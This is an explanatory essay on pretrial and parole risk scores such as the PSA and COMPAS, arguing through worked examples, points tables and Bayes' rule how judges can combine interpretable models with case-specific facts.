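# Combining interpretable risk models with a judge's own knowledge of the case

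## Risk scores in court and the decision a judge has to make

Judges and parole boards in the United States use risk scores when deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial, what sentence to impose, and whether to release a prisoner early. A risk score is a number or category that indicates how likely a person is to miss court, face a new arrest or reoffend. A judge has to combine the score with the rest of the case file, which often contains facts that the score leaves out. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that this is very hard when the judge cannot read the model behind the score.

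In an invented bail case, police arrest a 21-year-old man for stealing a car. He has another charge pending, one earlier conviction for a misdemeanor (a minor offence), and one missed hearing last year, after which the court issued a warrant. The judge has the charge sheet and a printout that rates his risk of missing court at 4 out of 6 and his risk of a new arrest at 5 out of 6. The printout recommends cash bail, which would keep him in jail until he deposits the money. His lawyer says he missed the hearing because he was in hospital. The scores don't reflect the hospital stay, so the judge must decide how much it should count. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) reports that such a review normally lasts a few minutes.

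Pretrial scores like this one predict missed hearings and new arrests between release and the end of the case. Scores for sentencing and parole cover a longer period and usually predict a new arrest or conviction, though parole boards also care about breaches of parole conditions. Risk dominates the bail decision because the law still presumes the person innocent and tells the judge to consider mainly the chances of flight and new crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) notes that New York's statute mentions only flight. A sentence also has to reflect what the offender deserves and what might deter others, which risk scores don't measure.

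A risk score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, object that this does not show whether bail would change the outcome, because some people would avoid a new arrest with or without it, some would be arrested again either way, and for some, cash bail would make a new arrest more likely.

### How the Public Safety Assessment works

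The printout in the invented case comes from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted statewide and many counties also use. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid researchers to build it. The PSA is a scoring system, a model that adds whole-number points for a few facts and converts the total into a risk. Its nine inputs are the person's age, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed hearings in the past two years, older missed hearings, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. It does not use race or gender as inputs.

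Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that helps courts run the tool, publishes the full points tables in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). Anyone can use them to score the invented case by hand.

| Fact about the man | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Current charge not violent | not used | not used | 0 |
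| Charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Final score | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

Every other input earns him zero. The violence score is a yes-or-no flag, which goes up at four points.

Every court that uses the PSA calculates the scores from the same points, but local officials, including judges, prosecutors and public defenders, agree on a grid that matches each pair of scores to a recommendation. Courts have called this grid a Decision Making Framework or, more recently, a Release Conditions Matrix. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes the one that Dane County, Wisconsin, used during a randomised trial of the PSA. That grid recommended a signature bond, which is a signed promise to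 return to court, if both scores were below 5, and cash bail otherwise. The man scored 5 for a new arrest, so the recommendation for him would be cash bail. The grid in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* places the same pair of scores at the fourth of five risk levels.

Without the missed hearing, his totals fall to 2 and 6, his scores fall to 3 and 4, and Dane County's recommendation changes to a signature bond. A judge with the tables can see that this one fact decided the recommendation. It is less clear whether the judge should remove the points. The researchers derived them from everyone who had missed a hearing, whatever the reason, and the tables do not show whether people with good reasons turn up more reliably afterwards.

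The judge receives a report on paper or on a screen. According to Imai and colleagues, it lists the three scores, the value of each input, the events in the criminal record that produced those values, and the local recommendation. The judge may follow the recommendation, change it or ignore it.

The tables also show gaps in the scores. A thirty-year-old man with no record who is charged with a first-degree violent crime gets the lowest score on both six-point scales and only two points toward the violence flag, too few to trigger it. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* warns policymakers about this kind of case and notes that many jurisdictions write extra guidance for it. Dane County's framework automatically recommended cash bail for several serious violent charges. APPR's guide also tells judges to consider the severity of the charge, what the lawyers and any victims report,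 and the person's work, family and housing, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each factor.

### What the numbers mean

Turning a score of 5 out of 6 into a probability requires counting what happened to people who received that score. A fact sheet by Stanford Law School (2019) gives these rates for the data used to develop the PSA. Of people with the lowest score for a new arrest, 10% were arrested again, and the rates for scores 2 to 6 were 15%, 23%, 30%, 48% and 55%. The rates for missing court ran from 10% at the lowest score to 40% at the highest. Violent arrests were rare, at only about 11% even in the highest of the six violence groups. The man in the invented case has a total right at a cut-off, so one point out of a possible thirteen separates a group with a 48% arrest rate from a group with a 30% rate.

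The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 30% is odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and 48% is about 0.92. The PSA's developers used logistic regression, a statistical method in which each fact multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, called an odds ratio. They then rounded the odds ratios to get the points. A judge therefore cannot assign a new fact a fixed number of percentage points, because the change depends on the person's starting probability. For example, a fact that doubles the odds takes a person at 10% to about 18%, a rise of eight percentage points, but takes a person at 50% to about 67%, a rise of seventeen.

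A risk model is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk have the predicted outcome. Suppose a county tells its judges that a score of 5 means a 48% chance of a new arrest. If 480 of the next 1,000 people released with a 5 are arrested, the figure is calibrated there. If only 300 are, judges who rely on it start from a risk that is much too high, before they add their own knowledge of the case. APPR concedes that a court adopting the PSA does not know its own rates until it has collected data. The development data are also limited to people whom earlier judges released. If those judges used facts outside the record to decide whom to release, the rates may not hold for the people they kept in jail.

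Researchers usually report a different measure, the AUC. It is the chance that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not, so 0.5 is equal to guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a model might give scores of 5 and 3 to two people who were arrested again, and scores of 4, 2 and 1 to three who were not. Of the six pairs with one person from each group, it ranks five correctly and one incorrectly (the 3 against the 4), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC depends only on ranking, so doubling everybody's stated risk would not change it.

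*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools. The AUCs ran from 0.64 to 0.73, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a survey of research on AI and judicial decisions. If we pair each person who had the predicted outcome with each person who did not, a tool in that range gives the wrong person the higher score in 27 to 36 of every 100 pairs, counting ties as half. Sentencing tools do about as well. A separate review found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. Few of these studies report calibration, which is more useful than AUC to a judge who wants to start from the score and adjust it.

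Desmarais and colleagues call the pretrial results good to excellent, which is generous for tools that put roughly three pairs in ten in the wrong order. That error rate leaves plenty of room for a judge with extra facts to do better, but such a judge could also do worse. Some critics reject risk scores altogether. One of them, the Pretrial Justice Institute, used to support the scores but now calls the predictions weak guesses based on data from a racist system, and says that the mathematics makes them look objective when they are not. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin reply that judges will estimate risk with or without a score, and that their unaided estimates are less accurate and harder to correct.

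### Models a judge can read, and COMPAS

The PSA is an interpretable model, meaning that its makers designed it from the start so that a person could read and follow it. Short lists of if-then rules are also interpretable. A black-box model is one whose calculation people cannot follow, according to Rudin either because the function is too complicated for anyone to grasp, as with most neural networks, or because its owner keeps it secret. The two kinds look alike to a judge, but publishing a secret formula would do little to help people follow it unless it was simple.

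A common remedy is a post-hoc explanation, a separate account of why a black-box model gave its output. Rudin warns that such an account can match the model's outputs but misdescribe how it reached them. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Because age and criminal record are both correlated with race in US data, an explanation that cites a defendant's race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model never used race.

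COMPAS, the best-known black box in American courts, is a commercial product from Northpointe, now called equivant. It became famous through *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica. *Machine Bias* described two people booked into jail in Florida for thefts of about $80 each. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and had a juvenile record of misdemeanors, scored 8, or high risk. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and had convictions for armed robbery, scored 3, or low risk. Over the next two years, Prater committed a major theft and Borden faced no new charges. Two cases prove little about a tool's accuracy, but the investigation also found more broadly that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future offenders almost twice as often as white defendants. The company disputes that analysis.

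People disagree about what goes into a COMPAS score. Rudin says it is computed from more than 130 factors. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant rejects a similar count of 137, saying that the great majority of these items measure a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. Outsiders also disagree about whether the formula is linear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite reconstructions that suggest it is a roughly linear sum of factors, while Rudin thinks it is nonlinear. If the reconstructions are right, COMPAS is a black box only because its owner keeps the formula secret.

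Rudin also reports that COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and suspects that many judges do not know this. The PSA has nearly the same gap, as the example of the thirty-year-old man shows, but anyone can see this in its points table.

Most risk tools in use are simple statistical scores rather than complicated machine learning models. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one exception, a system at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole. It uses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They find mixed evidence that such methods predict crime better than the older scores, perhaps because the inputs are few and simple. For most judges, then, the practical choice is between simple scores with and without a published formula.

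### Recorded facts, case-specific facts and noise

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use notation that helps separate the ways a judge might improve a prediction from the ways a judge might make it worse. Y is the outcome, such as a new arrest. The tool applies a formula f to recorded facts X, such as age and criminal history, to produce its prediction, f(X). The judge also sees X, along with case-specific facts U that the tool does not have and irrelevant cues, or noise, ε. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where g is the way the judge combines these. The final decision D depends on the predictions and on other aims, such as retribution.

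In the invented case, the pending charge and the missed hearing belong to X, the hospital stay to U, and the judge's tiredness at the end of the day to ε. U and ε are harder to separate in a real courtroom. The review places expressions of remorse under U and demeanour under ε, but a judge looking at a defendant would struggle to tell the two apart. The difference is whether the cue helps to predict Y, which the judge cannot see at the time.

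The amount of U also varies from court to court. In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and a defence lawyer could add how long the person had lived in the area and whether he had a job or family there. In four Utah counties, there was no hearing, and judges worked from the charges, the officer's account and whatever criminal history they chose to look up. Some of what lawyers mention may have little predictive value. The PSA's developers had data on employment, residence, family and drug use, and according to the Stanford Law School fact sheet, facts that required an interview did not improve the tool's predictions. This is evidence that broad categories such as "has a job" add little, but it has limited bearing on an unusual fact like the hospital stay, which no dataset of this kind is likely to record.

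Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use the notation to ask how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens when a judge receives its output as advice. Testing Rudin's claim requires splitting the question about advice into three. The first is whether judges know anything useful that isn't in the model, meaning that U improves the prediction of Y once X is included. The second is whether judges can add U to f(X) without error. They might give U the wrong weight, let ε affect their estimate too, or double count, which means adjusting a score for something it already includes. The pending charge, for example, supplied three of the man's seven points. If the prosecutor stresses that he had a case open when he was arrested, and the judge raises the risk for that reason, the judge has counted the charge twice. The third question is whether judges add U more accurately when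 they can see f itself and not only the number it produces. Even a judge who knows a useful fact and can see the points table could give that fact too much weight.

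## The argument that a readable model lets a judge add what it leaves out

Rudin makes this argument in one paragraph of a paper mostly about other faults of black-box models. A court's database records a charge, such as assault, but little about how the assault happened, and the circumstances may be much worse than the charge suggests. Other missing facts may point to a lower risk. A judge who knows such a fact should adjust the estimated risk, but it is hard to decide by how much. The natural guide is the weight the model gives to the facts it does use. A judge can't see those weights in a black box, so Rudin concludes that adjusting its score by hand is very difficult.

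Her example is the seriousness of the current crime, which COMPAS leaves out and judges have to weigh alongside the score. Suppose a man accused of a brutal assault has a COMPAS score of 6 out of 10. One judge may assume that the 6 already reflects the assault and leave the score unchanged. Another may know that it doesn't, but not know whether to raise the score to 7 or to 9. A note on the report would correct the first judge's assumption. The second judge needs the model's weights, meaning how much each input counts. Even the weights would not show whether a brutal assault makes a new arrest more likely, because the model has no weight for the seriousness of the current crime.

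Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, extend the argument in a reply to other researchers. One of these, the law professor Brandon Garrett, had found it odd that the Wisconsin Supreme Court, when it rejected a defendant's challenge to COMPAS in 2016, stressed that the score was only advisory and that judges could discount it, even though judges understood no better than the defence how COMPAS produced it. Rudin and colleagues think that a judge who can't combine outside facts with the score must either ignore it and rely on unaided discretion, or follow it, perhaps with a slight change, and so decide the case by a formula that neither judge nor defendant understands. This overlooks judges who adjust the score by a sensible amount without seeing the formula. People do something similar when they adjust a weather forecast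 for their own hillside, and a calibrated probability may be all they need.

Rudin and colleagues don't want judges to adjust scores freely. They argue that the score should be the baseline, because the human decision-maker is a black box too and no judge can work out risks from a large database in their head. They suggest that a court could let judges add only mitigating facts, so that the estimate can fall but never rise, or could cap the size of any change. The mitigating-only rule would stop a judge from raising the risk estimate for an unusually brutal assault, which is the case Rudin started with.

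Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, accepts part of this argument. In a field guide for users, it supports professional judgment alongside the score. The disagreement is over whether people need to know the formula to exercise that judgment well.

### Points as a common scale

Wang, Han and two colleagues, including Rudin, argue in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) that scoring systems should suit this task especially well because the points put all the inputs on one scale, where a judge can also place a new fact. They suggest, for example, that a judge might subtract three points for drug treatment to offset four points for past drug arrests.

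Rudin presents a small scoring system that shows how this would work. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of release and comes from RiskSLIM, an algorithm she developed with Berk Ustun. RiskSLIM searches for the whole-number points that minimise prediction error on past cases plus a fixed penalty for each fact the scoring system uses. A fact therefore gets points only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty.

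| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher threshold | 1 more |
| A prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The total converts into a risk as follows.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |
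| Odds of arrest | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 20.1 |

Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.72, the mathematical constant e. For a score s, the risk is 1/(1 + e^(1−s)).

Suppose a parole board is considering a 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for a local ordinance. He gets one point for the arrests and one for his age, for a score of 2 and a 73.1% risk of arrest. The board also knows that he finished a drug treatment programme in prison. If good research shows that people who finish it have half the odds of arrest of otherwise similar people, his odds fall from 2.72 to 1.36, and his risk falls to 57.6%. Halving the odds is equivalent to subtracting about 0.7 of a point, so a board that subtracted a whole point would get 50%, which is somewhat too low.

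Suppose a board member argues that the man is only 22 and that young men often reoffend, so the board adds a point. His score rises to 3, and his estimated risk rises by 15 percentage points to 88.1%. The table already includes a point for his age, so the board has mistakenly counted it twice. The members at least have a chance of noticing this because they can see the table.

The figure of one half in this example had to come from outside the table. The table shows how much a point changes the odds, and it lets the board compare treatment with facts it already has a feel for, such as being over 40, but it can't show how much treatment reduces risk. That effect is easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest three points for drug treatment. They don't tie this to a particular table, but a point in their own RiskSLIM tables has the same value as in this one. Subtracting three points would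 divide the odds by 20 and take the 22-year-old from 73% to 12%, which is an enormous effect to assume for any treatment programme.

### Omissions, weights and input errors

Reading a model could help a judge see which facts it omits, compare the weights of the facts it includes, and catch errors in the data entered. These benefits require different amounts of disclosure.

A judge can find out what a model omits from a list of its inputs. According to ProPublica, Northpointe said that its COMPAS formula includes education levels and whether the defendant has a job. The PSA includes neither. A lawyer who tells the court that her client has a steady job is therefore adding a new fact to a PSA score, but repeating something that COMPAS already counts. Even two models from the same research team can have different inputs. Wang and colleagues used RiskSLIM to build one table for Broward County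 in Florida and another for Kentucky, both predicting new charges over two years. The Broward table gives one point each for being 31 or younger, for at least four earlier misdemeanor charges, and for any charge in the last three years. The Kentucky table gives one point each at two, three and five prior arrests, and nothing for age. A judge who raised the risk estimate because a defendant was young would be counting age twice in Broward but adding a new fact in Kentucky. A list of inputs doesn't settle every case, because a model can partly count a missing fact through a related one.

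Comparing weights, however, requires the formula, or at least the part that shows how much each fact counts. A court could get the other two benefits from a black box by asking its owner for a list of inputs and each defendant's entries.

Rudin notes that typing mistakes appear to be common in COMPAS and sometimes determine whether a person gets bail. She calculates that if a form has more than 130 entries and clerks get 1% of them wrong, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the figure is about 73% for 130 entries and about 9% for the PSA's nine inputs. The difference comes from the length of the form, so a secret formula with equally few inputs would have the same advantage. A defence lawyer who is shown the entries can spot a wrong one without knowing the formula, but she needs the formula to tell whether the mistake changed the score, and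 so whether it is worth the court's time.

Even if every entry on the form is correct, a judge would start from the wrong number if the score was meant for a different kind of decision. Rudin and colleagues report that Broward County made pretrial decisions using a COMPAS score meant for parole.

### Why explanations of a black box don't supply the weights

Rudin thinks it is not enough for a vendor to keep its formula secret and give the judge an explanation of each score. A post-hoc explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that differs from the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of defendants, it misdescribes the model for the other 10%, and the judge can't tell which group a particular defendant is in.

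An explanation can match the model's output and still be wrong about which factors the model uses. An explanation that cites race when the model uses age and criminal record is worse than none for a judge trying to add outside knowledge. A judge who believed it might conclude that the model had ignored the defendant's youth, and so count youth a second time.

Other explanations are accurate but give too little detail. Rudin illustrates this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that most affected an image classifier. For a photograph of a dog, the highlighted areas look almost the same whether the map shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" or for "transverse flute". The courtroom equivalent would be a note listing age and prior arrests as the main factors. It would help a judge avoid double counting those two facts, but not decide how much a third should count. If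 COMPAS is a simple sum, equivant could print the exact contribution of each factor, but this would also reveal most of the formula.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the result, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan". Rudin mainly objects that there are usually several such changes, and the lender doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant and therefore most useful. She adds briefly that these explanations don't help people combine outside information with a black box.

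In the car theft case, the 21-year-old's total for a new arrest was at the cut-off for cash bail in Dane County. He would have got a signature bond if he had been 23, if he had no other charge pending, if he had no misdemeanor conviction, or if he had attended the hearing. All four statements are true, and a computer could print any of them. But the pending charge carries three points in the PSA table and the missed hearing only one, and a judge who saw only the counterfactuals would have no reason to think the two facts counted differently.

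### What the makers of COMPAS disclose

When equivant rejected the count of 137 inputs in 2018, it said that the risk assessment has only six. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questionnaire items behind the violence score alone. Both figures could be right, because the company's guide for practitioners presents the violence score as a sum of five terms, several of which are scales that combine separate items: age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and vocation and education. The chance of an input error depends on the number of items. At Rudin's 1% error rate, a form with 26 entries has about a 23% chance of containing a mistake, far below the chance for a form with 130.

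The two sides also disagree about who can see the formula. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replying for the company in 2020, wrote that every agency using the tool has full access to its risk variables, logic and scoring processes. Rudin and colleagues answer that the person who receives the score does not have this access. They also point out that Wisconsin requires any pre-sentence report containing a COMPAS score to warn the court that the company has used its trade secrets to prevent disclosure of how the factors are weighed. If that warning is accurate, sentencing judges in Wisconsin lack the information that Rudin says they need, even if the agencies have it.

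The COMPAS practitioner's guide gives an equation for the violence score in which age has a single fixed weight, so each extra year should lower the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues analysed scores from Florida and found that they didn't follow this pattern. Jackson and Mendoza replied that the equation was an informal description for practitioners, and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues take this to mean that COMPAS may convert age into some other quantity before weighting it. If so, the company's own guide would mislead a judge about how much youth counted, just as a bad post-hoc explanation would, because it disclosed only part of the model.

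The positions have moved closer. Rudin and colleagues noted in 2020 that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent, which would protect its business without keeping the formula secret. The company also said its model was a logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables. Such a model would be reasonably easy to follow once published.

### Whether readable models predict less accurately

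A judge who starts from a readable but less accurate score might end up worse off, since the facts the judge adds would first have to make up for the lost accuracy. Rudin says it is a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age and number of convictions. She suggests that simple models might do well because, for many datasets, many quite different models are about equally accurate, and the larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. She presents this only as a possible explanation, so the evidence that simple models are as accurate has to come from direct comparisons.

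Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough of these. Their Broward data covered 1,954 people who received COMPAS scores before trial in 2013 and 2014, and their Kentucky data about 250,000 people. They predicted six kinds of reoffending over six months and over two years. In Kentucky they counted only new charges that led to a conviction, while in Broward they had to count any new charge. They trained each model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every fifth. The table gives the average AUCs for any reoffending within two years.

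| Model | Form | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | many decision trees combined | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Random forest | many decision trees combined | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| Logistic regression | a weight for each of about 40 facts | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | a graph for each fact, plus some pairs | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Additive Stumps | weighted yes-or-no facts | 0.651 | 0.748 |
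| CART | a single decision tree | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| RiskSLIM | a short points table | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| PSA | a points table | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | a secret formula | 0.631 | no data |

Wang and colleagues classify the first three models as non-interpretable and the next four as interpretable. They count the logistic regression as non-interpretable because it uses so many facts. The best interpretable model came within 0.01 of the best non-interpretable one in both places, and the gap was at most 0.026 in the other tasks. They conclude that interpretable models are practically as accurate as non-interpretable ones.

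That conclusion holds for the Explainable Boosting Machine and Additive Stumps, but much less well for points tables. In Kentucky, RiskSLIM, which produces points tables, had an AUC 0.051 below XGBoost's, so it ranked about five more pairs in every hundred in the wrong order. The Kentucky results varied by only about 0.003 between test sets, so chance can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues recommend points tables, the models that lost accuracy, as the easiest to add outside facts to.

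Additive Stumps offers a compromise. Its Kentucky model has 28 yes-or-no lines, each with a decimal weight. Having at least two prior arrests, for example, adds 0.68, which roughly doubles the odds. No judge would add up these weights in court, but a computer could, and the judge could still read them. Eight of the lines concern age, and a judge would have to add all eight to find that being 20 rather than 48 raises the odds by about 36%. A court could print that total on the report, which would give judges a common scale with almost no loss of accuracy.

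For most courts, the relevant comparison is between RiskSLIM and the tools they already use, not between RiskSLIM and XGBoost. RiskSLIM roughly matched the PSA in Kentucky and COMPAS in Broward. However, the new models had an advantage because Wang and colleagues trained them on local data to predict the exact outcome in the test, while the developers of the PSA built it from cases across the country to predict arrests before trial. When Wang and colleagues trained the interpretable models in Broward and tested them in Kentucky, the AUCs for general reoffending fell by between 0.046 and 0.12, which is at least about as much accuracy as was lost by replacing XGBoost with a short points table.

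They also checked whether higher scores went with higher rates of reoffending in Kentucky, which matters to a judge who starts from the score. This pattern held for RiskSLIM on both general and violent reoffending. It held for the Explainable Boosting Machine on general reoffending, but the results for violence were irregular. It also held for the PSA's raw points for a new arrest, except at totals of about 10 and above, which few people reach. This is a weaker test than full calibration because it doesn't check whether the stated percentages are right.

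### Even simpler rules

CORELS, another algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, produces a list of if-then rules. It minimises the share of past cases that the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if that reduces the errors by at least one percentage point. From the Broward data it produced three rules for predicting an arrest within two years:

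- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the prediction is no arrest. Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and false alarms in Broward. The list is about as readable as a model can be, but it would not help a judge much with an extra fact. The judge can see that the prediction for a 19-year-old man depends only on his age and sex, and so knows that it leaves out everything else about him. But the list has no points and gives no probability, so the judge has nothing to adjust. Rudin and colleagues say they don't recommend using the list, but they value it because people can see what it does and criticise it.

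The company behind COMPAS, equivant, objects that researchers making such comparisons may tune a tiny model to one dataset and then test it on the same data. It raised this in 2018 about a different study, in which a two-question scale matched COMPAS, and also argued that the tie confirmed how well COMPAS predicts. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by testing on people they had left out of the training data. However, they compared their models with COMPAS only in Broward, and Rudin has a stake in algorithms she helped create.

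A separate team, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), provides support in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*. They studied 165,000 non-violent cases from a large city where judges could legally consider only whether the defendant would return to court. Their simple model used two facts, age and the number of earlier missed court dates. To build it, they fitted a logistic regression, rescaled the results so that the largest was 10, and rounded them.

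| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 6 | one | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | two | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | four or more | 10 |

One version of the rule releases everyone with a total below 10.5 and requires bail from the rest. The man accused of stealing a car would get six points for his age and six for the missed hearing, so he would need bail. If a judge disregarded the missed hearing because the man was in hospital, his total would fall to six and he would be released.

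Jung and colleagues compared this table with a random forest that used 64 facts about each case, and the two performed almost identically at every cut-off they tried. They also estimated that the 10.5 rule would release 84% of defendants without bail, compared with the judges' 69%, while the share missing court would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. Rounding worked very well here, although Rudin says that rounding a logistic regression tends not to give accurate models and gives this as one reason she prefers RiskSLIM.

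The estimate about judges is less secure than the comparison with the random forest. Jung and colleagues could not observe what would have happened if judges had released defendants they instead required to post bail, so they filled in those outcomes with a statistical model. That model assumes that judges did not act on relevant facts missing from the data, which is close to assuming that judges have no useful case-specific knowledge. The researchers tested how much hidden facts could change the results, and their conclusions held. The comparison between the readable model and the random forest depends less on the assumption because both were scored on the same filled-in outcomes.

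The mixed evidence in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 survey does not overturn this conclusion for crime prediction. However, the models in all these comparisons used short lists of facts about age, charges and criminal record. Rudin limits her claim to structured data like this and accepts that the choice of algorithm matters much more for raw data such as images and speech, where neural networks have brought major gains.

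Much of what a judge knows about a case comes from the police officer's sworn account, which is free text, and the lawyers' arguments, which are speech. A model that could process them might use facts that now reach only the judge, such as a hospital stay or the details of an assault, but it would probably be a black box. Its extra accuracy would then have to be weighed against whatever a judge could add to a readable score. Rudin thinks interpretable models can eventually handle raw data too. Her colleagues have built image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with typical examples and show the user the matches. She reports that they are about as accurate as the black-box networks they are based on, but her example is identifying a species of sparrow, which is very different from assessing an officer's account of an arrest.

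## What theory says about adding private knowledge to a prediction

Psychologists argued about facts that formulas leave out long before courts used modern risk scores. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared formulas with clinicians' judgment and found that the formulas usually predicted at least as well. He also described a case in which anyone would abandon the formula. A sociologist's equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind the equation contained none, so the equation has no term for them, but the sociologist can tell without data that the professor will probably stay at home.

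However, many facts can look like "broken legs", exceptions that justify overriding a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, reported that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and introduce more errors than they correct.

Arithmetic shows why this is easy to do. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions about 100 people and gets 80 right, and a judge reverses ten of them. If the judge picked the ten at random, they would on average include two mistakes and eight correct predictions, leaving 74 right. To improve on the formula, the judge has to reverse a group of predictions that are mostly wrong, when only a fifth are wrong overall. A formula that gets only 65 right is easier to improve on, because 35% of its predictions are wrong.

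### Bayes' rule and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule gives the correct size of an adjustment. In terms of odds, it is a multiplication:

odds after learning the fact = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a fact is the share of people with the outcome for whom the fact is true, divided by the same share among people without the outcome. If 10% of people who are later arrested had finished a treatment programme, compared with 20% of people who are not, the ratio is 0.5, so learning that a person finished the programme halves their estimated odds of arrest.

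*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor flags 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, and an AI system has the same rates. Each flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 70. One flag raises the chance of disease from 0.1% to only 6.5%, but two flags raise it to 83.1%, which may be enough to start treatment even if one flag isn't.

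Multiplying by 70 twice is correct only if the flags are independent, both among people with the disease and among people without it. If the AI system reads the same X-ray as the doctor and always gives the same result, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 1 once the doctor's flag is known, and the chance of disease stays at 6.5%.

A broken leg is such strong evidence that the exact likelihood ratio hardly matters. The professor's 90% chance of going out is odds of 9 to 1. A likelihood ratio of one in a hundred lowers that chance to about 8%, and a ratio of one in fifty lowers it to about 15%, so he probably stays at home in both cases. Most of what lawyers tell judges is much weaker evidence, so an error in the ratio can change the outcome of the case.

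### Facts that overlap with the score

In the RiskSLIM example, halving the 22-year-old's odds of arrest because he had finished drug treatment cut his risk from 73.1% to 57.6%. Halving the odds assumed research that compared people who were otherwise similar. A statistic about everyone released from prison can give a very different answer, because people who finish treatment may also tend to have shorter records, which the score already counts.

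The invented figures below show how this happens. They cover 20,000 people, half with a score of 0 and half with a score of 2.

| Group | Odds of arrest, everyone | Finished treatment, later arrested | Finished treatment, not arrested | Odds of arrest, those who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 0.37 | 1,291 | 4,387 | 0.29 |
| Score 2 | 2.72 | 1,170 | 538 | 2.17 |
| Both | 1.00 | 2,461 | 4,925 | 0.50 |

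Across both groups, the people who finished treatment have half the average odds of arrest. Within each group, their odds are only a fifth below the group's average. The two figures differ because 5,678 people with a score of 0 finished treatment, compared with 1,708 people with a score of 2, so finishing is partly a sign of a low score. The parole board already knows that this man's score is 2, so halving his odds would wrongly give him credit for other people's shorter records. The right likelihood ratio for him is 0.8, which gives odds of 2.17 and a risk of about 68.5%.

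Suppose that in a second county with the same arrests and scores, 20% of the people later arrested and 40% of the rest had finished treatment at every score. Finishing treatment again halves the odds of arrest overall, but here it also halves them among people with a score of 2, so 57.6% is correct. If RiskSLIM had no data on treatment, it would produce the same points table in both counties, so a board could understand every line of the table and still not know which answer was right.

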